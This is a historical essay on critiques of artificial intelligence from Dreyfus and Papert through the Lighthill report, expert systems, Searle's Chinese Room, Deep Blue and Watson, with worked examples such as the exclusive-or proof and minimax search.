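*Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things outside the center of attention. Dreyfus quotes a chess player who, thinking aloud for Newell and Simon, began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and only then started to work through moves and replies. The player can hardly have found the rook by searching, since Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought that the rest of the board, though the player wasn't examining it, made the rook's part of it look interesting.

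The second form, *essence/accident discrimination*, is the ability to see what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed a program to plan its proofs by first ignoring minor changes to a formula. They had classified eight of its twelve rules for changing formulas as essential and the other four as inessential. Dreyfus thought that making this division required the insight, and that the program did only the routine work that followed.

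Dreyfus illustrated *ambiguity tolerance*, the third, with an example by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher who had turned against the field's more ambitious aims. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. He thought giving the machine an encyclopedia would not help, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test, and it is never exact.

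Recognizing a face or a painter's style takes all three at once. Dreyfus used them to sort intelligent activities into four areas.

| Area | What distinguishes it | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | None |
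| III. Simple formal | Exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal | Exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, Go, the harder parts of mathematics | Slight |

AI had succeeded in areas I and III, and researchers had taken this as a sign that it would also succeed in areas II and IV. Dreyfus did not want to abandon the work. He proposed that people and computers cooperate, and predicted that a chess player who could leave the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent.

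### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT with Marvin Minsky, answered Dreyfus with a long, angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus's evidence of stagnation was out of date, since nearly all of it came from the field's earliest papers. He also accused Dreyfus of ignoring the size of the machines. If a program failed on a small computer, one could still ask what a computer with a million times the capacity would do, but Dreyfus's theory took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Papert thought outsiders mistook a maturing field for a stagnant one. He compared AI to aviation, where early researchers built whole airplanes and later ones might spend a career on metals.

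Dreyfus put checkers in area III of his four areas partly because of a technical error. He said a program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. If a position has seven legal moves on average, which Papert gives as a plausible figure, there are 7²⁰, or about 80,000 trillion, sequences of twenty moves, and a machine that checked a million a second would need about 2,500 years. Dreyfus may have meant that a program could look that far only along a few forced lines of play, but Papert pointed out that chess programs could do that too. Either way, checkers and chess differ in degree, and Dreyfus had not shown that they belong to different kinds.

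Papert also accused him of two fallacies. The first, the "superhuman human" fallacy, was to hold machines to a standard that no person meets. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses could never consider everything that might matter, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod. Human bettors don't consider it either, and they lose money. In the second, the "unthinkable" fallacy, Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine a procedure as a sign that there was none. He had written that a computer could not use context to interpret words, because each word's meaning depends on the context and the context depends on the words, and so the program would go in a circle. Papert replied with two equations:

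x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Here too each unknown depends on the other, yet anyone who has learned algebra can find that x is 100 and y is 1.

These replies refute Dreyfus's claims of impossibility, but they don't show that programs of 1968 could understand ordinary language. Papert did not claim that they could, and he conceded that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

### Did Simon hide his difficulties?

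Dreyfus had also accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of bad faith. He wrote that they kept silent while their chess program was losing its games, and that in 1962 Simon published an article giving the impression that his prediction of a computer world champion had almost come true.

Papert went back to the article and found no such suggestion. The article reported a set of rules for finding a forced checkmate, which Simon called a "program" by analogy. Simon stated several times that the rules covered only lines of play in which every move gives check. Four months later, a paper from the same group described the existing chess programs, including their own, as mediocre. Dreyfus himself had quoted it three pages after making the accusation.

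The charge that Simon misled his readers does not hold up, but a smaller complaint may. Dreyfus said that no detailed report on the program appeared after 1958, and Papert's defense covers only what the group published from 1962 on. Dreyfus's bibliography also lists both the frank paper and the December 1962 admission, which he had praised for its candor, under Newell's name alone.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had written that Gelernter's program discovered a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof compares triangle ABC with the same triangle read as ACB. The two match, so angle B equals angle C. Dreyfus pointed out that the proof goes back to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Papert added that Gelernter's program had not produced it. Minsky had found it in 1956 by working through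 a set of proposed rules by hand, and people had exaggerated the story as they repeated it.

### The chess game

Dreyfus wrote in a 1965 RAND paper that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Soon afterward Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, wrote one that could. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against it, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment.

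Papert reports that Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had predicted nothing. That is a fair reading of the sentence, which is in the present tense and follows a review of existing programs. But Dreyfus had also written that progress had slowed because AI was near a boundary, and that optimism now "borders on self-delusion". If Greenblatt's program, which played creditable tournament chess, was a significant advance, the boundary was not where Dreyfus thought. Otherwise, he was saying only that machines would not soon be superhuman.

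The program's method matters more than its win over a philosopher. It used search guided by rules of thumb, which Dreyfus expected to fail in area IV. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means about 730 million sequences. Programs of the time cut this number by considering only plausible moves, which a separate routine selected. Greenblatt's could be set to consider every move for the first few steps, so that it would not miss a simple trap. Deep Blue later relied on search too.

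### Did Dreyfus object to digital computers or to the methods of 1965?

Dreyfus argued that digital computers themselves were inadequate, although his sympathizers often say that he was attacking a particular style of programming. In the summary of the RAND paper, he wrote that significant developments in areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the brain. He repeated the point in a 1967 article, quoted by Papert, saying that some device could produce intelligent behavior, since the brain does, but that a digital computer could not.

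His arguments establish much less than this. They apply to programs that work through explicit lists of exactly specified facts, features or rules. Dreyfus assumed that a digital computer could run no other kind, because it operates on separate, definite symbols. Papert saw that this was a pun on "definite". The symbol x is definite as a mark in a program but can stand for a number that nobody knows yet. Similarly, a computer can store a neural network's weights as exact numbers although none of them states a fact or a rule.

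Dreyfus himself came close to this point when he granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including the workings of a brain. He set the possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take too long. He did not consider a middle course, a neural network that learned from examples, though Frank Rosenblatt had been working on such machines, called perceptrons, since the late 1950s.

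So Dreyfus *concluded* that digital computers were the wrong machines, but he had evidence only against the programs of his day.

### The later verdicts and neural networks

Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972, and opinion of him has remained divided. In his 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier wrote that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments right, and that researchers might have acted on them sooner if he had been less aggressive. He also reported Minsky's opinion that such critics misunderstood the field and should be ignored. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig interpret Dreyfus's criticism as aimed at systems of logical rules that do not learn, and remark that a book whose title said so might have had less impact.

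On that narrower reading, Dreyfus was largely right about area II. Programmers never did write down the rules for recognizing a face or translating ordinary prose. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes an early attempt to write rules of this sort, in which students interviewed people about how they told an "8" from a "B". The rules people gave consistently failed when programmers tried them. People could do the job but could not say how, much as Dreyfus had argued. Neural networks succeeded at such tasks because nobody has to state the rules. Even on this reading, Dreyfus was wrong about chess.

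The broader reading, that digital computers could not do these things at all, is false. The networks that now recognize distorted patterns and translate ordinary prose run on digital computers, and they do not work by simulating a brain's chemistry. Dreyfus was waiting for a different kind of computer, and he quoted with approval Shannon's 1961 remarks about a machine of this sort. Even if these networks count as that computer, built in software, he was wrong to think that it could not be digital.

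The success of neural networks also does not show that they do these tasks as people do. Dreyfus distinguished between simulating human behavior and simulating human thought, and a network could do the first without fringe consciousness or anything like it. This argument is a form of the no-understanding claim, which his mistake about digital computers does not refute.

In the same memo, Papert dismissed the "romantic" idea that intelligence might emerge from randomly connected, self-organizing machines, and classed its supporters with Dreyfus as extremists. He expected intelligence to come from large amounts of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. He was right that an intelligent system would have to be large, and that failures on the small machines of the time proved little. But the systems that eventually translated and recognized patterns got most of their knowledge by training,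 and their makers usually cannot say what operations the systems perform on it.

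## Official reviews, funding cuts and expert systems, 1966–1988

AI researchers could ignore a philosopher like Dreyfus, but not the government agencies that paid for their work. Between 1966 and 1973, reviewers for the American and British governments concluded that large parts of AI had fallen far short of researchers' promises. During the same period, Minsky and Papert published a mathematical critique of neural networks, the main rival to symbolic AI.

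### The ALPAC report

American agencies began funding machine translation in the 1950s, largely to read Russian documents. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a 250-word vocabulary, and newspapers reported it as a breakthrough. In 1964 the National Research Council, worried about the lack of progress, appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had listed the failings of computers at the 1961 panel.

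The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, write that the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

This was a judgment about a service the government was thinking of buying. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, agreed in 1973 that machine translation had failed as technology but denied that the work had been worthless. Its researchers had tried to state exact procedures for handling language. They had learned that a program can't finish analyzing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning, and a cost comparison could not measure that knowledge.

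### What "Perceptrons" proved

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) was about the learning machines that Frank Rosenblatt had built. In the simplest version, a training procedure sets the weights of a single threshold unit like McCulloch and Pitts's. Such a unit can learn "and" and "or", but not "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t would have to meet four conditions:

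| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Since t is greater than 0, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t, but the last row requires it to be less. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so longer training or a faster computer would not help.

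A second layer of units solves the problem. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third takes the "or" with weight 1 and the "and" with weight −1, with a threshold of 1. The third unit outputs 1 only when "or" is true and "and" is false, which is exclusive or. Researchers in the 1960s knew this, but they had no good way to train the middle units. When a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, a slight change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, so the error doesn't show which weights to adjust. Backpropagation later avoided this problem by using units whose output changes smoothly.

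The book's main results went beyond exclusive or. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of fixed detectors between the picture and the trained unit, and a detector that received both inputs could have handled exclusive or. Minsky and Papert proved that to determine whether a picture has an odd number of black dots, at least one detector must receive input from the whole picture. They also proved that no fixed number of dots per detector is enough to determine whether a figure is in one piece in pictures of every size.

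These theorems still hold. Minsky and Papert also offered what they called an intuition, that networks with more trained layers would prove equally sterile, and they were wrong. According to Russell and Norvig, the book reduced funding for neural networks to almost nothing. The book probably wasn't the only cause, since symbolic AI was competing for the same money and Rosenblatt, the best-known advocate of neural networks, died in 1971.

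### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an opinion from outside the field. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, set his survey beside four commentaries. Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

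| Category | Work | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | Machines that replace people at a specific task, such as reading print, translating or working out chemical structures | Some respectable results, but far fewer than researchers had hoped |
| C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Models of the brain and of mental processes, which scientists can compare with experiments | Much the same, with most of the benefit going to psychology |
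| B, building robots, or the "bridge" | Programs that imitate human abilities in a small artificial setting, such as a chessboard or a table of blocks | General failure |

He counted any program of the third kind as a robot, even if it had no body. He thought the purpose of this kind of work was to supply ideas to the other two, and that without it AI would not be a single field. He expected automation to merge with engineering over the next 25 years, and the brain models to merge with psychology and neurobiology.

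His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, which had already kept GPS from scaling up. The more pieces of knowledge a program has, the more ways there are to combine them. Suppose a program has 20 facts and has to find the group of them that solves a problem. Each fact is either in the group or not, so there are 2²⁰ groups, about a million. A computer that checks a million groups a second takes about one second. With 40 facts it takes about 13 days, and with 60 about 36,500 years. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more facts in the same time. This is why Lighthill thought the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain in computing power.

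Programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion if people told them where to look. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of a chemical compound from the masses of its fragments. It succeeded because its makers had studied the chemistry in great detail. Lighthill concluded that programs work when they contain a lot of human knowledge about one subject, but he counted this against AI because the intelligence in such programs came from the people who wrote them. Chess programs, for instance, judged positions by a formula based entirely on human experience, and the computer contributed speed. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". This is close to the claim that AI has made no advance, though he did not object to specialized programs.

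He discussed one exception, Winograd's program for conversing about blocks, which he called a remarkable achievement. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a tabletop. He thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider subject.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, said that the "B" in category B should stand for "basic". Its researchers wanted to find the general principles of intelligent behavior, whether or not brains used them and whether or not they saved money. They had developed most of the field's concepts and programming languages, which both other categories used. Sutherland thought it didn't matter that people supplied the heuristics, since finding out how to express human knowledge in a program was one of the goals. He defended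 robots, arguing that a programmer who types in a description of a scene has already done much of the work of seeing. Researchers learned how messy real images are only when they connected cameras.

Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of airflow, not to link aircraft design with the study of birds. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' publications without asking for their views.

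Not all the commentators sided with AI. Needham largely agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed collection of activities. Even Sutherland thought most of Britain's basic AI research was about seven years behind that of the American laboratories.

In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy argued that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main subject. He said AI researchers studied how to represent information and solve problems, and that the answers depended more on the problem than on who was solving it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system as proof that ordinary engineering could beat AI. McCarthy replied that the system worked because radio signals guided the plane to a straight,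 clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy also pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. This answers the suggestion that they had overlooked the problem, but not the objection itself. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems, and he had no general solution.

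John McCarthy's criticisms of his own field were in some ways sharper than Lighthill's. He wrote that many papers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone reports getting a computer to do something new without explaining what made it work. He also asked the inventors of general schemes, such as the General Problem Solver (GPS), to express their hopes more cautiously. He thought the field was progressing faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences.

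Lighthill was right that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system that organized a large body of knowledge for itself. He was wrong about some narrower tasks. He wrote that recognizing handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and that learning from examples could work in speech recognition only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks and shops were selling dictation programs, and both kinds of program relied heavily on learning from examples.

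### Were the 1970s a winter?

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest that follows disappointed expectations. Many histories date the first to about 1974–1980. In Britain, according to Russell and Norvig, the government ended support for AI at all but two universities. Large-scale funding did not return there until the Alvey program of the 1980s. In the United States, a 1969 law known as the Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to direct its funding to work with a military purpose. Before that, the big laboratories had spent DARPA's money much as they liked.

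Other historians doubt that the decade was a winter. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", as Muehlhauser reports. He thought the prospect of useful applications had kept overall funding up while basic research suffered. The historian Thomas Haigh found that SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, almost tripled its membership in what were supposedly its darkest years, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

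These accounts partly measure different things, since the cuts fell on a few large laboratories while the number of people in the field grew. Neither funding nor headcount shows how much the programs improved. Daniel Crevier, who also wrote a history of AI, thought the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years before. Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, found the MIT laboratory growing explosively when he visited it in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, researchers were finding that their methods did not work on larger problems.

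### McDermott and the names of programs

In 1976 Drew McDermott, a young AI researcher, criticized his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that assume what the programmer still needs to prove. A programmer who calls his main loop "UNDERSTAND", for example, may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". The web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

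*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same idea, gives his example of a semantic network, a diagram in which labeled links join concepts. A programmer might record that happiness is a state of mind like this:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

To a human reader this looks like knowledge about happiness. Now rename the second term:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)

The computer treats the two lines identically, provided that the programmer makes the change everywhere. Any knowledge of happiness in the program must therefore lie in its other facts and how it uses them, and here there may be almost none. McDermott argued that programmers read meaning into their own code, as ELIZA's users had read meaning into its replies.

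The test is good at removing a bad reason for believing that a program understands, but it can't show that a program doesn't understand, because one that did would also keep working after someone renamed its parts. A columnist in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's concludes that such programs will never understand language as people do, but the names don't support that conclusion. McDermott (1976) was not dismissing the field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He wrote that most AI workers were responsible people, then joked that saying anything good about anyone was beyond the scope of the paper.

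### How an expert system worked

By the end of the 1970s many researchers had stopped looking for general methods and were building expert systems, programs that contained expert knowledge of one subject. The first to succeed commercially was R1, also known as XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered computers as lists of parts, and R1 checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together.

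R1 kept a description of the order in its memory, along with a note of the task it was working on. Its knowledge consisted of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". It repeated three steps:

1. Compare the "if" part of the rules with the memory.
2. Choose a rule that matches. If several match, prefer the one with the more specific conditions.
3. Carry out its "then" part, which changes the memory.

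One simplified rule is "If the task is to check the order, and the order has a disk drive but no cable for it, add a cable." Another is "If the task is to check the order, start fitting parts into cabinets." Both match an order with a missing cable, but R1 applies the cable rule first because it has more conditions. Once the order includes a cable, only the other rule matches, so R1 starts fitting parts into cabinets. The programmer doesn't have to list the steps in advance, because the contents of the memory determine what R1 does next.

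A large order has a vast number of possible layouts, but R1's rules held enough knowledge at each stage to pick an acceptable next step, so it rarely had to go back and try another. Lighthill had drawn the same lesson from DENDRAL, about relying on knowledge more than search. R1 would also have passed McDermott's renaming test, since its value to DEC did not depend on anyone believing that it understood cables.

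By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig. Another widely repeated figure is $40 million over six years, about a sixth as much per year. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system.

### The 1984 panel

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence met in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 1984, as investors and new companies were rushing into the field. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel there on whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott opened with a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a DARPA program that included self-driving military vehicles, would collapse. Japan's Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers would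 go nowhere, every startup would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

Roger Schank of Yale, who worked on programs that understood stories, was more worried. Big companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior Defense Department officials. He also regretted that students were building expert systems instead of doing science. Schank told the audience that he had described his new educational software to the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge as containing no AI, and Selfridge had replied that it sounded like expert systems. Minsky was not on the panel, though some later accounts credit its warning to him as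 well as Schank.

Selfridge's joke raises the question of whether expert systems were new. The old-ideas claim is partly right here, since DENDRAL dates from 1965. The general approach was nearly 20 years old in 1984, and faster, cheaper computers had certainly made it more practical. But better computers alone could not have configured DEC's orders. That also took rules, and collecting them was most of the work. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the panel that the real change had been the discovery of how much knowledge mattered. He described a useful system as "10% AI and 90% other", and expected a mild "AI dusk" rather than a winter.

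John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI. In his experience they expected less from it than he did, and he thought they would become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA also expected many failures, but enough successes for the government to keep paying. Someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1. McDermott named several, including the Drilling Advisor, and said that DEC was using four or five others. He couldn't say how much companies used the systems outside DEC or what those systems saved.

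### The decline after 1987

Much of the scenario that Drew McDermott had thought unlikely came true on about the schedule he gave. The market for Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language most American AI researchers used, collapsed in 1987. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI. Most companies selling Lisp products had failed by the early 1990s, and the Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its original goals.

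The collapse of the Lisp machine market is weak evidence about whether AI programs worked. Buyers switched from this special hardware to ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun, which could now run the same programs for less money.

The problems with expert systems are better evidence of a technical limit. The systems could make absurd mistakes on unusual inputs because they had no general knowledge. They also did not learn, so every new DEC product required somebody to write new rules and check that they did not interfere with thousands of old ones. Even R1 eventually cost too much to maintain. These problems are strong evidence against the hope that programmers could reach general intelligence by adding more rules.

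Few people in the 1980s had promised human-level intelligence, though. Muehlhauser found that the excitement was mostly about useful programs for narrow purposes. By that standard, the results were mixed. Many systems never earned back their cost, but R1 and DuPont's programs saved their owners money for years. DARPA officials later said that a single planning program, which the military used to schedule transport in the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI.

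## Chess, Jeopardy! and the argument about "cheap tricks", 1980–2014

Dreyfus had argued that computers would fail at tasks requiring ordinary human judgment. In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made an argument that would hold even if they succeeded. Over the next three decades computers beat the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and each time Searle replied that the computer had understood nothing.

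### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle accepted what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He rejected strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them.

His example was Roger Schank's work at Yale on programs that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will conclude that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained a description of what normally happens in restaurants.

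Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, and they identify every character by its shape alone. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument has four steps:

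1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs it.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough.

Many AI researchers answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

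This reply to the "systems reply" works only if nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. Searle defended it by arguing that a stomach also processes information under some description, so the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things. But the reason for suspecting that the Chinese system understands is that it gives sensible answers to questions about the hamburger, which a stomach can't do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle's scornful remark about "bits of paper" showed he had misunderstood the systems reply.

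Other researchers proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle answered that some of the Chinese sheets could then come from the camera, and some of his answers could move the arms, without his knowing it, and that he would understand no more than before. He also noted that this "robot reply" gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding.

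Class notes by MacCormick summarize the philosopher Margaret Boden's stronger version of the robot reply. Boden denied that a brain itself has full understanding, so it would not matter that the man, who plays the brain's part in the robot, has none. She also argued that learning a language means setting up causal connections between words and the world, and that a running program is more than a pattern of empty symbols because it has real effects.

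Searle accepted that machines could think, since he regarded people as machines that do. But he thought that understanding came from the physical powers of the brain, and that a program copies only the brain's formal pattern. He answered the proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's nerve cells one by one by imagining a man working a set of water pipes, with one connection for each junction between cells. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

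In his Chinese Room argument, Searle claimed that a program could perform perfectly and still understand nothing. Because he assumed perfect performance, his argument doesn't support the claim that AI has stalled.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, thirty years after the date in Simon's prediction. Searle described how Deep Blue worked in The New York Review of Books in 1999, in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The machine usually looked twelve moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. It scored each resulting position on about 8,000 factors, such as which pieces remained and how freely they could move. Then it worked backward to find the move that led to the best result.

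Suppose the machine has two moves, A and B. After A, the opponent's replies can leave the machine at +3 or −5. After B, they can leave it at +1 or 0. Move A offers the highest score, but the opponent will choose the reply that gives the machine the lowest. So A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. It applies the same rule at every level, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

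Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. If every position offers 30 legal moves, there are about 530 quadrillion sequences of twelve moves, which would have taken it 84 years. But it didn't need to examine them all. Once it had found a move that guaranteed a score of 0, it could reject another move as soon as it found a reply that would leave it with a score of −5, without checking the other replies. In the best case, this left about 1.5 billion sequences, which it could examine in about seven seconds.

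Searle argued that Deep Blue was not playing chess, because it was manipulating symbols that could just as well have stood for dance steps, while Kasparov was looking at a board and planning a strategy. A person who followed the same program by hand might win games without knowing they were chess. Searle wrote that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers, and that the result was no more a blow to human dignity than a pocket calculator is. Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that Searle had caricatured his book. He said he had discussed Deep Blue to compare human and machine approaches to chess, and denied offering it as proof of superior intelligence.

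### The AI effect

Kurzweil had predicted that once a machine won at chess, people would say the game had never really mattered. Searle saw no reason for them to say that. Yet according to American Heritage, once the excitement had passed, most people thought the victory showed something only about chess.

Defenders of AI see this as unfair, and they have good evidence that the standard changed. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues wrote that nobody believed checkers, chess or Go to be essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people don't excel at them. At least for chess, that is a judgment made in hindsight.

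Changing the standard can be a reasonable response to evidence. In people, skill at chess seems to go with other mental abilities, so in 1958 it was natural to suppose that a machine would need those abilities too, but Deep Blue showed that it didn't. It would be unfair, though, to dismiss each task once a machine can do it without ever naming one that would count.

Searle avoided that charge because he had said in 1980 that no performance would prove understanding, but this also meant that no performance could refute him. A critic who wanted a testable claim had to name a task in advance.

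### Watson and Toronto

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson won two games of *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings, who held the record for consecutive wins, and Brad Rutter, who had won the most money. Information Today's *IBM’s Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (2011) reports that the prize was $1 million. On the show, the host reads a clue and the contestants race to press a buzzer and answer.

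Watson used several search methods at once, from simple keyword search to programs that analyzed the grammar of the clue, and these produced thousands of candidate answers. Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose own question-answering program was a model for some of these methods, said in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) that the most important part of the design was how it judged the candidates against one another. Other programs scored the evidence for each candidate, and a formula with trained weights combined the scores into a confidence level. Watson pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough, and it could do so in as little as ten milliseconds. In one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues, so speed accounts for part of the victory.

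Watson's most famous mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both human players answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, which anyone familiar with that city's airports would know is in Canada. The New Atlantis (2011) explains that no word in the clue is strongly associated with Chicago, so a method based on association had little evidence for the right answer.

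Watson had only 14 percent confidence in Toronto and 11 percent in Chicago, its second choice, according to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2015). The clue came in the final round, where every contestant has to answer, so Watson could not stay silent as it normally would have. The blog points out that human contestants get confused too. The mistake is still odd, because a person might forget the airports but would not treat the country as one piece of evidence among many.

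Katz called Watson a great achievement but thought its blunders, chiefly the Toronto answer, showed that it was not capable of anything like human cognition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, said in Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy* that even a larger Watson would not be humanlike. Searle repeated the Chinese Room argument in the *Wall Street Journal*, under a headline that Warthen, in *Just FYI*, quotes as "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". His argument did not depend on errors like the Toronto answer, because he would have said the same of a machine that made no mistakes.

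David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, told Discover that his goal had been "to simply solve a task". Watson succeeded by that standard, and neither Katz nor Searle denied it.

### The MIT panel of 2011

Three months later, MIT held a symposium on brains, minds and machines as part of its 150th anniversary. The panel included Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky, according to Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*. Technology Review reported that Minsky said there had been a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and "then something went wrong". He complained that students were excited about robots that played soccer or danced, but nobody was making the robots smarter.

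This differs from the claim that AI has made no progress since the 1960s, because Minsky counted the 1970s as a good decade. He was also not a neutral judge, since his own approach, symbolic AI, dominated the field in the decades he praised.

Chomsky's complaint was about the kind of progress. He granted that statistical models of language had some successes, but he said they relied on a notion of success new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". In his view, a program that trains on a million conversations and then predicts the next word in another very accurately has explained nothing about language, just as a program trained on video of falling objects could predict where they will land without containing a law of gravity.

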